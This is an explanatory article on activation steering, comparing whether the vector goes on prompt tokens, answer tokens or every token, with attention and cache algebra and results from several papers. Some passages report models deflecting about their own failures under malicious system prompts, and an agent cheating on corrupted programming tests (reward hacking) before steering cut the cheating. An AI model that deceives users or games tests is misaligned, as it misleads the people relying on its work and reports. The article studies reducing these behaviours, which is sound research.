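# Where in the Token Sequence to Apply a Steering Intervention

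## How an edit at one token reaches the others

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves without retraining it. It adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations as the model runs, which shifts the output towards a behaviour such as refusing, sounding cheerful or answering in German. The model keeps a separate set of activations for every token, so anyone who steers it must also choose which tokens receive the vector. The beginner's guide *Implementing activation steering* mentions the first token, the last token and every token as options, and chooses every token without giving a reason.

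Researchers have since steered the prompt alone, four tokens of the prompt, or a single token just before the answer, and several report that these narrower edits do less damage to the model's other abilities. Whether this is surprising depends on how much of an edit reaches other tokens. Some tokens can never receive any of it, and others receive a fraction that can be found with a short calculation.

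### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and numbers their positions from the start. It turns each token into a vector, usually of a few thousand numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers (28 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, two open models that steering researchers often use). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the stack in terms of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps for each token. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an "unembedding" matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

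Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The feed-forward block processes each token separately, so an edit to one token's vector can affect other tokens' vectors only through attention.

An attention block contains several heads, and each head computes three shorter vectors from every token's residual stream: a query, a key and a value. When a token reads from the others, the head takes the dot product of the reading token's query with the key of each token in view, which gives one score per key. A softmax converts the scores into positive attention weights that add up to one. The head then averages the values using these weights, and the model adds the result to the reading token's residual stream. A token's key therefore affects how much weight it receives, and its value is the content it passes on.

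Most language models use causal attention, in which each token can read only itself and earlier tokens. The model enforces this with a mask: before the softmax it replaces the scores of all later tokens by large negative numbers, and their weights come out as zero. Token 5 reads tokens 1 to 5 and nothing after them. (Models with bidirectional attention have no such mask, and for them the reasoning below needs changing.)

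*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) gives the standard account of generation, which has two stages. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and fills the KV cache, which stores every token's keys and values at every layer. In decoding, it produces the answer token by token, and each new token's query reads the full cache. The model does not recompute old entries because, with causal attention, later tokens cannot change them.

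The model predicts the first answer token at the final prompt token, because its output at each position is a prediction of the next token. Its predictions at earlier prompt positions go unused, since the prompt already supplies the next token there. In a chat model, the final prompt token usually belongs to the template around the user's message, such as the line break after the word "assistant".

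### The steering vector and its two positions

The most common steering vector is a difference of means. One takes a set of texts that show the behaviour and a set that do not, runs the model on both, and records the residual stream at a chosen layer. The vector is the average over the first set minus the average over the second. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, collected 500 responses that a model wrote under an instruction to show a trait such as joy or evil. For the other side they took 500 responses that showed the opposite trait, or 500 that a model produced from an empty prompt. Steering then replaces the residual stream h at the chosen layer and token by

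h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength.

The norm of residual stream activations varies with depth and between model families, so the same α can be negligible in one place and overwhelming in another. To correct for this, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales v to unit norm and multiplies it by the norm of the activation it is added to. An α of 0.5 then adds a vector with half the norm of the original activation, in any layer of any model. The experiments sweep α from 0 to 1.

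This procedure uses two token positions. The extraction position is the token whose activations are averaged, and the application position is the token, or set of tokens, that receives the vector. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate design choices and uses the final prompt token for both. In *DISCO*, Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025) extract from the final token of each example, because it can attend to the whole sequence, and add the vector at every token. Taimeskhanov and colleagues average over all the tokens of a response and apply the result to the tokens of a prompt.

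*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) learns the steering vector by gradient descent instead of extracting it. The vector is applied at the intended tokens during training, so it fits those positions from the start. The paper also reports that the best direction for a few prompt tokens differs from the best direction for the whole sequence, and that one cannot simply convert a full-sequence vector into a prompt-only one. This complicates any comparison between positions. If a vector works when applied at every token but fails when applied at only four, those four tokens may be a poor place to steer, or the vector may be the wrong one for them.

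### The rule of reach

In a model with causal attention and a fixed text, adding a vector to the residual stream at position i, just after layer l, can change activations only at position i and later positions. Earlier positions cannot attend to position i. Position i changes in every layer above l because the residual stream carries the added vector upwards. Later positions change only through attention in layers above l, because the keys and values that position i supplies to layers 1 to l come from its residual stream before the edit.

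Belitsky and colleagues call an edit's spread through the remaining layers vertical and its spread to future tokens horizontal. The two can combine, since a token that picks up the edit in layer l + 1 can pass it to a third token in layer l + 2. The edit may therefore reach the end of the prompt even if no head connects the edited token directly to that position.

During generation, an edit can also affect later tokens by changing which token the model picks, since that token becomes part of the context for every later one. This can happen even if no altered activations remain in the cache.

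An edit at one token cannot change the activations at earlier tokens, and this has practical consequences. In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from one run into another to see whether the output changes. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) leaves out all positions before the first token that differs between the runs, because the activations there are identical and patching them would change nothing. The same limit applies in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), which optimises a piece of extra input until its effect on the activations resembles that of a steering vector. The extra input can match a target that includes the prompt's own activations only if it comes before the prompt.

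However, reaching a position does not guarantee a useful effect there. In the same experiment, with German as the target behaviour and 30 prompts for Gemma-2-2B, a prefix scored 60 percent at strength 2 when the target covered only filler tokens outside the prompt, and 33 percent when the target also covered the prompt. At strength 3, the scores were 67 and 30 percent. At strength 1, the broader target scored higher, but only by two of the 30 prompts.

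An edit after the last layer affects only the prediction at its own position, because no attention layer remains to carry it to other tokens. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky et al., 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a steering vector at a single layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to improve its mathematics. When that layer was the last one, the vector raised accuracy mostly by making the model more likely to begin its answer with the word "To". Appending "To" to the prompt without the vector recovered about three quarters of the gain. A last-layer edit at any prompt token before the final one would have no effect on the answer, because the model doesn't use the prediction there.

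An edit in a higher layer leaves fewer layers in which later tokens can attend to it. In a 32-layer model, an edit after layer 8 leaves 24 such layers, while an edit after layer 30 leaves two. A late edit can still work well at the final prompt token, because it passes directly up through the remaining layers at that position to the prediction of the first answer token. An edit at an early prompt token can affect the answer only through attention from later tokens, so a late edit there leaves few layers for them to pick it up and even fewer to pass it on. Early prompt tokens that don't respond to steering in a late layer might therefore still respond to the same vector in an earlier one.

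During generation, the KV cache carries the effect of an edit from earlier tokens to later ones. If a program adds the vector only during prefill, the altered keys and values remain in the cache, where every answer token can attend to them. Bao and colleagues describe steering at prompt tokens as working mainly by implicitly editing the cache.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) uses the same fact to isolate the effect of the cache. The experiment applies a concept vector to layers 21 to 42 of a 64-layer Qwen model while the model caches the first user message and a reply. The reply's text is already fixed, so the vector cannot change it. The experiment then removes the vector, sends a second message asking whether anyone has injected a concept, and measures the probability of answers such as "yes" and "no". Any effect of the vector on those probabilities must come from the keys and values stored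 during the first turn.

One can also edit the cache directly. Belitsky and colleagues let prefill finish unmodified, then add one vector to the stored keys and another to the stored values of a single token, at every layer. The pass that stores the final prompt token's keys and values also produces the prediction at that position, so an edit made afterwards cannot affect that prediction. Belitsky and colleagues therefore append a neutral token, such as a line break, to the prompt so that the edited entry is in place before the answer begins.

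### What one attention head passes on

The rule of reach says where an edit can go. How much of it arrives depends on attention weights, and a single head is enough to see how. Consider one reading token and keep its query q fixed. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the head's output o as

o = (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …) / (a₁ + a₂ + …), with aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

Here kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of visible token j, and d is the dimension of the key vector. The attention weight of token j is aⱼ divided by the sum of the a's over all visible tokens.

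Now edit one of the visible tokens. Let w be its attention weight before the edit. The edit adds some amount Δ to its value, and it also changes its key, which raises its score by some amount δ. Raising the score by δ multiplies that token's a by exp(δ) and leaves the others alone, so its new weight is

w′ = w·exp(δ) / (1 − w + w·exp(δ))

Subtracting the old output from the new one gives the change that the reading token receives:

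w′Δ + (w′ − w)(v − u)

where v is the edited token's old value and u is the average value of the other visible tokens, under their old weights. The term w′Δ is the added content, scaled by the new weight. The remaining term appears only when the weight has moved. If the edited token now attracts more attention, the reading token also takes in more of what that token carried before the edit, and less of everything else.

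Suppose the edited token has an attention weight of 0.2, and the edit adds 1 to its value along some direction without changing its score. The reading token then receives 0.2 of the added content. If the edit also raises the score by 1, the weight becomes 0.2 × 2.72 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2.72), or about 0.40, so the reading token receives about twice as much of the added content. The combined weight of all other tokens drops from 0.80 to about 0.60. If the edit instead lowers the score by 1, the weight falls to about 0.08, and the reading token receives only that fraction of the added content.

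The sign and size of δ depend on the query of the reading token, so the same edit can make one later token attend more to the edited token and another attend less. These effects can also differ between attention heads. Choosing a steering vector for its effect on the output gives no direct control over them.

When every visible token receives the same edit, all the scores rise by the same δ. The factor exp(δ) then cancels from the numerator and denominator of each weight, so the weights do not change. Each value rises by 1, so the reading token receives a weighted average that is also higher by 1. That is five times what the single edited token delivered at an unchanged score. When only some of the tokens are edited, the same formula applies, with w as the total weight of the edited tokens. As long as the weights do not change, a stronger edit at one token can in principle replace weaker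 edits at many, as Zhu and Zhu analyse in detail.

Sinii and colleagues also derive the full-delivery result for a vector added to the values of one head at every token, and their experiments offer some support for it. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they trained a vector at the second-to-last layer, which leaves one layer of attention above it. Adding the vector only to the values of a single head in the last layer was enough to match its full gain, and a vector trained to act after the attention block did equally well. Attention there behaved like the addition of a fixed vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, a vector acting after the attention block again did as well, but no single head accounted for what attention contributed.

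### Steering queries, keys and values separately

The derivation kept the reading token's query fixed, but full-sequence steering also edits the reading token, which changes its query. Torop and colleagues work out the effect of adding a constant vector to a head's queries, keys, or values at every token.

A constant on the keys does nothing. It shifts every score that a given token computes by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the shift. A constant on the values arrives in the head's output whole. A constant on the queries redistributes attention. For two visible tokens i and j, adding a vector r with strength α to the query multiplies the ratio of their weights by

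exp(α r·(kᵢ − kⱼ) / √d)

so that tokens whose keys point along r gain weight at the expense of the rest. The query edit brings in no new content at that head. It changes which of the existing content the reading token collects.

Torop and colleagues also prove that adding a mean-difference vector to the input of an attention block, at every token, amounts to steering the queries and values of all its heads with one shared strength. They then tested whether separate strengths work better. Across four behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, one of their variants came first in 13 of 16 comparisons. The largest margin was for promoting corrigibility in Gemma. On a judge model's scale of 1 to 4, the unsteered model scored 1.56, compared with 3.03 for steering with a shared strength and 3.61 with separate strengths.

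Queries could be steered three to eight times as strongly as values before the output suffered, which suggests that using the same strength for both keeps the queries far below their useful range. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Llama did better with query steering when it chose between two printed answers (84.4 percent, against 79.0 with value steering), but much better with value steering when it wrote the answer itself (83.1 percent, against 65.8 with query steering). Torop and colleagues hypothesize that query steering helps with multiple choice because the prompt already contains the correct answer, so the edit can direct attention to it. This explanation fits the algebra.

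Where the vector is added determines how it affects attention, so prompt-only steering differs from full-sequence steering in kind as well as in amount. When every token carries the vector, its effect on the keys cancels, while its effects on queries and values remain. When only prompt tokens carry it, its effect on the keys matters, because edited tokens compete for attention with unedited ones. The answer tokens start with unedited queries, which change only after attention brings in information from the edited prompt.

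Torop and colleagues derive the cancellation without position encodings and state that the argument extends with minor modifications. Many current models, however, rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. An edit to the residual stream enters before that rotation, so the change in attention score depends on the distance between the two tokens, and the attention weights can change somewhat even when every token receives the same vector. The value edit still arrives in full because the weights still add up to one.

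### Why a very large edit at one token stops gaining

The model normalizes the residual stream before each attention block, which changes the size of the edit that reaches the keys and values. The arithmetic so far has assumed that the edit reaches them at full size. As Ferrando and colleagues explain, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which brings every vector to the same length before a learned rescaling. A common variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction. With either method, attention receives the direction of the residual stream but not its length.

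Normalization limits how much of the steering vector one token can pass to others. Suppose the vector is at right angles to the token's own activation and α times as long. After normalization, the part along the steering direction is α/√(1 + α²) of the total length, and the part left from the original activation is 1/√(1 + α²). At α = 1 both are 0.71. At α = 5 they are 0.98 and 0.20, and at α = 10 they are 0.995 and 0.10. Going from 5 to 10 therefore adds less than 2 percent to the steering content available to other tokens and halves the original content. The token's key is limited in the same way, so its attention weight also levels off. Past a certain strength, steering one token harder no longer compensates for leaving the others unsteered. If the answer depends on information at that token, such as a name from the question, a strong edit largely erases that information for every later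 token that attends to it in the layers above.

The edited position has no such protection. Its residual stream carries the full αv to the final layer, where it outweighs everything the later layers add. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that when every position receives the vector, the prediction depends only on the steering vector as the strength grows without bound. At a strength of 200 with a "depression" vector, tokens such as "sadness" and "despair" were among the ten most likely to come next. The damage to the model's general predictions grows with the square of the strength near zero, but levels off once the output no longer depends on the input.

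How much a very large edit harms the text therefore depends on its position. At an early prompt token, the edit ruins a prediction that is never used, and the rest of the model receives only the capped signal. At the final prompt token or any generated token, it ruins the prediction of the next word of the answer.

Normalization can also interfere with an edit that was trained for its layer. When Sinii and colleagues trained one vector per layer in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vectors at layers 23 and 24 reached an average accuracy of about 21 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, while those at layers 22 and 25 reached about 36 and 38 percent. They attribute the drop to the normalization at the input of layer 25. The vectors acted at every token, so the choice of position did not cause the drop. A researcher who compares positions at a single layer could still encounter this problem and might wrongly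 attribute it to the tokens chosen.

### The position choices in use

Similar names can refer to different interventions. Zhu and Zhu use "full steering" to mean intervening at every generated token, while the full-sequence vectors of Bao and colleagues also cover the prompt. Bao and colleagues write "p2+s2" for edits to the first two and last two prompt tokens.

| Choice | Tokens that receive the vector | When the edit happens |
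|---|---|---|
| Full-sequence steering | Every prompt token and every generated token, as in Torop and colleagues | Prefill and every decoding step |
| Steering throughout the answer | Every generated token, the "full steering" of Zhu and Zhu | Every decoding step |
| Prompt-only steering, whole prompt | Every prompt token, the main setting of Taimeskhanov and colleagues | Prefill |
| Prompt-only steering, both ends | The first few and last few prompt tokens, such as p2+s2 in Bao and colleagues | Prefill |
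| Final prompt token only | One token, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues test as an alternative | Prefill |
| Prefix Steering | A short span that starts at the final prompt token, often one or five tokens long in Zhu and Zhu | Prefill, then at most a few decoding steps |
| Cache edit | The stored keys and values of the final prompt token at every layer, as in Belitsky and colleagues | Once, after prefill |
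| Selected answer tokens | The generated tokens that some rule picks out | Some decoding steps |

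## The case for steering every token

A trait such as honesty or a warm tone runs through a whole answer, but the model chooses each token separately and can drift back to its usual behaviour at any of them. An edit made once, before the answer begins, remains in the KV cache, where it competes for attention with each new unedited token. If all attention scores were equal, a single edited token would receive 2% of the attention among 50 visible tokens and 0.2% among 500. Researchers who favour continued steering therefore keep adding the vector for as long as they want the behaviour to last.

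An early edit can also fail long before dilution matters. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, steered Mistral 7B towards a language, a level of formality, or safe or unsafe content by adding vectors to the outputs of its attention heads. When they steered only the first generation step, the model almost never answered in the requested language. Asked to name two types of desert biome, it began with "Due", Italian for "two", then continued in English with "Due to the arid climate". Steering every step at the same strength produced a full Italian sentence. First-step steering did well only for safe and formal answers, which the model gives by default.

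In the same experiments, a strength that fell steadily to zero over the course of the answer preserved the effect and harmed fluency less than a constant strength. Scalena and colleagues had suspected that constant steering might become disruptive late in an answer, because the tokens already written in the new style increasingly influence the next ones. An answer that starts with twenty words of Italian will probably stay in Italian. Honesty is harder to sustain this way, since a model can admit one failure and conceal the next.

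### From prompt positions to the whole answer

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced Activation Addition in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. The method runs the model on two short texts, such as "Love" and "Hate", padded to the same length, and takes the difference between their activations at a chosen layer, position by position. This gives one vector for each token of the padded texts. The method multiplies these vectors by the steering strength and adds them to the activations of the user's prompt, starting at a chosen position. In GPT-2-XL, a vector for weddings changed the topic more than 90 percent of the time at the best layer, compared with about 2 percent for the unsteered model.

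*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) moved the edit to the answer and replaced the single pair of texts with hundreds of multiple-choice questions. Each question appears twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the letter of the opposite answer. The vector is the average difference in activations at that letter, and the method adds it at every position after the user's prompt and nowhere else. Unlike the token-by-token difference between two prompts, a vector averaged over many questions doesn't correspond to particular positions in a new text, so it makes sense to apply it throughout the answer.

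In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or modification) raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. These scores depend on a single answer letter, so they cannot show whether an effect lasts. The open-ended tests, in which GPT-4 rated free-form answers, are more relevant here. The vectors moved those ratings in the intended direction for all seven behaviours. Panickssery and colleagues limited the steering strength because larger values made the text worse. They describe Activation Addition as inconsistent across behaviours and prompts, but their own method changed both the vector and the positions, so its success does not show which change mattered.

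### All tokens or the answer alone

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) compared steering every token, including the prompt, with steering only the generated tokens. They steered throughout generation partly because of an earlier finding that safety training mainly governs the first few tokens of an answer.

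Each test starts with a malicious system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. In the honesty test, this prompt gives the model a role and a failure it has committed, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and instructs the model to deflect. An affected user then asks about the matter, and an answer that omits the failure counts as dishonest. In the compassion test, the system prompt makes the model dismissive towards a user in distress. The honesty test used 112 prompts and the compassion test used 40, with answers of up to 1,024 tokens.

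Herbster and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. They trained a linear classifier on activations averaged over whole answers and used its direction as the steering vector. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and, separately, for coherence. They then looked for the layer and steering strength that gave the highest trait score while keeping coherence at 90 percent or more of its level under a benign system prompt.

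The table gives results for uniform addition, which adds the same vector to every steered token. Each cell shows the trait score, with coherence in brackets.

| Model and trait | Malicious prompt, unsteered | Generated tokens only | All tokens | Benign prompt, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, honesty | 24 (94) | 38 (91) | 75 (89) | 93 (95) |
| Llama, compassion | 25 (88) | 62 (93) | 78 (87) | 81 (94) |
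| Qwen, honesty | 31 (94) | 45 (91) | 80 (93) | 94 (95) |
| Qwen, compassion | 20 (91) | 60 (93) | 71 (95) | 83 (95) |

In Llama, steering all tokens closed 74 percent of the honesty gap between the malicious and the benign prompt, while steering only the generated tokens closed 20 percent. The figures for Qwen were 78 and 22 percent. The choice mattered less for compassion, where steering only the generated tokens closed 66 percent of the gap in Llama and 63 percent in Qwen. Herbster and colleagues also tested two conditional methods, which edit only the tokens that the classifier marks as misaligned. All-token steering scored higher on the trait there too, and therefore in all 12 comparisons. It usually lowered coherence by only two to six points in Llama, and not at all in Qwen.

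They suggest that editing the prompt tokens weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to answer. This fits the rule of reach, since editing only the generated tokens cannot change the instruction's entries in the KV cache.

However, this explanation makes the result weaker evidence for continued steering. The gain came from steering the prompt as well as the answer, and the study has no prompt-only condition to show how much steering the answer contributed. The harmful instruction was also in the prompt, which favours any method that intervenes on the prompt. The comparison is good evidence against steering the answer alone when the context causes the bad behaviour.

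### Concepts spread across a long response

Steering a concept that appears in every sentence of an answer doesn't always require editing every sentence. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that control such concepts.

Generative Causal Mediation starts from pairs of nearly identical prompts. In one pair, the question "What is truth?" comes with an instruction to answer in prose in one prompt and in verse in the other. The model answers each prompt in about 128 tokens. The method then runs the prose prompt again, but patches one attention head with its activations from the verse prompt, and measures how much this raises the log-probability of the entire verse answer relative to the entire prose answer. Scoring entire answers avoids having to find a single token that stands for "verse".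 The method ranks the heads by this effect and steers the top few percent.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested three tasks (inducing refusals, reducing sycophancy and switching to verse) on three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. An answer counted as a success only if judge models gave it top marks for the concept, relevance and fluency. Steering at most 5 percent of the attention heads achieved a success rate of at least 80 percent in every combination of task and model except refusal in SOLAR-10.7B. Across all the steering strengths and numbers of heads they tried, the success rate averaged 40 percent for heads ranked by activation patching, 34 percent for heads chosen with linear probes and 27 percent for random heads.

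The experiments computed a separate vector for each token position and applied it at the same position in the prompt. Steering only the prompt could therefore turn a whole answer into verse or criticism, which weakens the argument that changing a trait throughout the answer requires steering throughout the answer. Steering was less reliable on new datasets, where success rates ranged from 10 to 30 percent for sycophancy, 40 to 80 percent for refusal and 20 to 80 percent for verse. The study compared attention heads, not positions, so it doesn't show whether also steering the answer would have helped.

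### How strong an edit each position tolerates

A steering strength that is harmless when applied to some tokens can be ruinous when applied to others. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give figures for this in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, which set out to explain why the same vector works on some prompts and fails on others. They hypothesize that concepts overlap in the model's activations, so prompts differ in how sensitive they are to the parts of a vector that point away from the ideal direction. To test this under the usual steering practices, they first had to find how far they could raise the strength for each choice of tokens.

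| Tokens that receive the vector | Maximum strength, Gemma-2B-IT | Maximum strength, Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Final prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

Each limit is the smallest strength at which most cases gave corrupted or incoherent output. The vectors were differences of means taken at the final prompt token, and answers were at most 32 tokens long.

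The highest limit is about 17 times the lowest in Gemma and 27 times the lowest in Llama. A strength of 5 brings the output to the point of collapse when applied to the whole prompt, but it is a tenth or less of the limit at the final prompt token. Adding up the strength over all edited tokens doesn't make the limits comparable either. Gemma's limit was 50 both at one token and over 32 output tokens, although the total strength was 50 in the first case and as much as 1,600 in the second.

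The pattern also suggests that the damage comes from steering the earlier prompt tokens. The final prompt token can be steered on its own at a strength of 50, so it is unlikely to be what breaks the output when the whole prompt is steered at 5. Steering every prompt token weakens the original content of the entire question, leaving the answer tokens no clean version to attend to. Steering only the output tokens leaves the prompt intact. Extending the edit from all prompt tokens to all tokens lowers the limit only from 5 to 3.

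In these short answers, steering the prompt seems to do more harm than steering the output. But damage that builds up slowly would hardly show within 32 tokens, so the limits of 50 and 80 for output tokens may be much too high for a thousand-token answer.

### What a fair comparison must match

The steering strength required to produce the desired behaviour also depends on position. If one position can be steered ten times as strongly before collapse but also requires ten times the strength to work, it has no advantage. Using the same α for every choice of tokens therefore tests each choice at a different point in its own range between no effect and collapse.

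A fair comparison tunes the strength separately for each choice of tokens. Let E(P, α) be the amount of the target behaviour, and D(P, α) the damage, when the tokens in the set P receive the vector at strength α. For a given level of damage d, one finds, for each P, the strength at which D(P, α) = d, then compares E at those strengths. Repeating this for several values of d shows whether one choice is better at all of them or only when steering is weak. The strengths tested must go high enough to reach d for every choice, and the tuning should use different prompts from the final test.

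A fair comparison also needs a separate vector for each choice of tokens, because Bao and colleagues found that the best direction depends on which tokens receive it. The model, decoding settings and answer length should be the same across choices, and the layer should be either the same or tuned separately for each. Answers must be long enough for an effect to fade or damage to accumulate, and scoring successive parts of each answer separately would reveal both.

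Herbster and colleagues met part of this standard, because they set a floor for coherence and then looked for the highest trait score. But they searched the same range of strengths for both choices of tokens. When they steered only generated tokens toward honesty, five of the six selected strengths were the highest in the range. Coherence in those five cases was still between 89 and 93, above the floor of about 86, so stronger edits might have recovered more honesty.

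It is unclear how much more steering a model tolerates when only the generated tokens are steered. In Qwen, at the same uniform strength of 5, coherence was 91 when only the generated tokens were steered and 93 when all tokens were. This comparison doesn't show the large extra tolerance that Gao and colleagues found for output tokens in short answers.

### Damage from repeated edits

Critics of continued steering argue that repeating an edit at every token damages fluency and reasoning. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) reports that constant steering works for persistent behaviours such as a given sentiment, but can trap the model in loops like "Since Since Since". A constant strength also ignores differences between tokens. In models that process images and text, *Steer Where It Matters* (2026) measured how steering changed the probability of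 each token in a fixed answer, and found that uniform steering disturbed many tokens that had little to do with the image.

Herbster and colleagues had Llama talk to a simulated user in distress for ten turns while steering every token uniformly towards compassion. Llama's coherence declined over the conversation, and the share of repeated four-token sequences within a single reply rose from about 4 percent to about 18 percent by the ninth turn. Uniform steering also lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, by about 13 points with the honesty vector and about 7 with the compassion vector.

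Defenders of continued steering reply that weaker or conditional edits avoid much of this damage. Scalena and colleagues, for example, tried a falling steering strength. Herbster and colleagues limited the damage most with a conditional method that corrects each misaligned token in proportion to how misaligned it is. This method kept MMLU within about 3 points of the unsteered score of 82.2 and kept repetition within replies stable. But it steered Llama less effectively, with an honesty score of 62 compared with 75 for uniform addition.

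Steering every token can reduce an unwanted behavior without hurting performance on ordinary tasks. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios through Representation Engineering*, steered Qwen3.5-27B while it worked as an agent on programming tasks. Some of the tasks had corrupted tests that only a cheating solution could pass. Without steering, the model cheated on 27 percent of these and solved 75 percent of the ordinary tasks. With an optimized vector added at every generated reasoning token, it cheated on 0 percent and solved 82 percent of the ordinary tasks.

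This is the best evidence against the claim that repeated edits necessarily damage reasoning, though it comes from one model. It may have helped that Meek and colleagues trained the vector with the addition already in place, which fitted it to this kind of use, and that they left the prompt unedited.

*VERS* (2026) provides evidence on fading. It adds a vector at paragraph breaks to remove expressions of doubt from a model's reasoning, making about 36 edits per answer. These edits removed 99 to 100 percent of the detected doubt at every point up to the fiftieth paragraph, whereas random vectors of the same length had no such effect. The steering stayed effective through long answers even though it left most tokens unedited.

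## The case for steering only the prompt

An edit made during prefill stays in the KV cache, so every token of the answer can attend to it directly. Advocates of prompt-only steering conclude that editing a few prompt tokens can control a whole answer, and that editing the answer's tokens as well mostly makes the answer worse. An ordinary instruction, such as a request for verse, likewise appears once in the prompt and affects every line that follows.

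Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, tested how much behaviour the prompt's cache can transfer between models. They fine-tuned three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks, then had the original models write answers while attending to the fine-tuned models' prompt caches. The original models largely adopted conventions such as always answering in German or refusing harmless requests. They mostly did not gain skills such as extracting records in a structured format. Much of the shift came from a few positions, especially the template tokens and the final prompt token. It seems a changed prompt cache can bring out behaviour a model is already capable of but is a poor way to add an ability.

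### Representation fine-tuning

The practice of editing the first few and last few prompt tokens comes from representation fine-tuning, which Wu, Arora and colleagues (2024) introduced in *ReFT*. The method freezes the model's weights and learns a small edit to the residual stream at the first p and last s tokens of the prompt, in chosen layers. Its main version replaces the activation h with

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

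The rows of R are a few orthogonal directions. The edit replaces the activation's values along those directions, Rh, with Wh + b and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. A steering vector is a simpler edit because it adds the same vector to every activation.

Wu and colleagues used this method to train Llama 2 7B to follow instructions, and a judge model preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 85.6 percent of the time. Full fine-tuning reached 80.9 percent, and LoRA, a popular method that trains small additions to the weights, reached 81.5. On short commonsense questions, LLaMA 7B scored 80.2 percent with the edits and 74.7 with LoRA. On arithmetic problems that require written working, however, it averaged 42.6 percent with the edits and 46.9 with LoRA.

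*ReFT* attributes the weakness in arithmetic to the difficulty of the task and to the length of the answers, because an edit made before the answer begins has less effect when the answer is long. Length can't be the whole explanation, because answers to general instructions are often long too. The results also fit the division Loos and Eberle found between conventions and skills.

In *What is representation finetuning?* (2024), Wu and colleagues write that they had not expected edits to prompt tokens to control long answers. To test how much text one such edit could produce, they trained a minimal edit, confined to a single direction, to make LLaMA 7B recite the opening of *Alice in Wonderland* from a fixed prompt. This worked for up to 2,048 tokens in almost every layer. The book was probably in the model's training data, so the edit may only have had to trigger recall of the passage, not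 store it.

### Training the direction and the strength together

Bao and colleagues used the same positions for their Prompt-Only Steering Vector. The method adds one vector, at one layer, to the first p and last s tokens of the prompt (p2+s2 means the first two and last two) and adds nothing to the answer tokens.

They also changed how the steering strength is set. Earlier work had trained the vector at a fixed strength of 1, which gave almost no steering. A later method varied the strength during training, then tried 14 strengths on each finished vector to find the best. Bao and colleagues instead train the strength α along with the direction v. In one training step, the product αv changes by

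(Δα)v + α(Δv) + (Δα)(Δv)

The first term comes from the change in strength, the second from the change in direction, and the third from both together. Bao and colleagues require each term to keep a moderate size as the model's width n grows, so that training keeps changing both quantities and neither diverges. The product of the two learning rates must therefore be constant. They make the rate for α proportional to √n and the rate for v proportional to 1/√n. The entries of v start at around 1/√n, and α starts at β√n, where β is a constant to tune. For a model about 2,000 wide, √n is about 45, so β = 2 gives a starting strength of about 90.

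The constants still need a search, but only once for each layer of a model. By the paper's estimate, the extra searching saves more work than it adds after about 55 vectors. Joint training also helps full-sequence steering. On AxBench, a benchmark of concepts, it raised the full-sequence score from 0.80 to 0.92 in Qwen2.5-32B. Bao and colleagues therefore used joint training for both kinds of vector when they compared positions, to separate its effect from that of position.

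### Which prompt tokens to edit

AxBench measures how well a model works a given concept into its answers to unrelated questions. Each concept has 72 training examples. For "terms related to biochemical compounds and their effects", one example pairs a question about the colours of Christmas with an answer that discusses anthocyanins and chlorophyll. A judge model scores each new answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

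The table shows the best overall score for each choice of tokens, averaged over ten concepts, with the best concept score in brackets. Bao and colleagues searched over training settings and picked the best value of each score separately, so the two figures may come from different vectors.

| Tokens that receive the vector | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 0.65 (0.97) | 0.86 (1.17) | 0.93 (1.27) |
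| Whole prompt | 0.54 (1.12) | 0.71 (1.41) | 0.88 (1.58) |
| First four (p4) | 0.59 (0.63) | 0.73 (0.85) | 0.94 (0.97) |
| Last four (s4) | 0.69 (0.83) | 0.77 (1.03) | 1.08 (1.24) |
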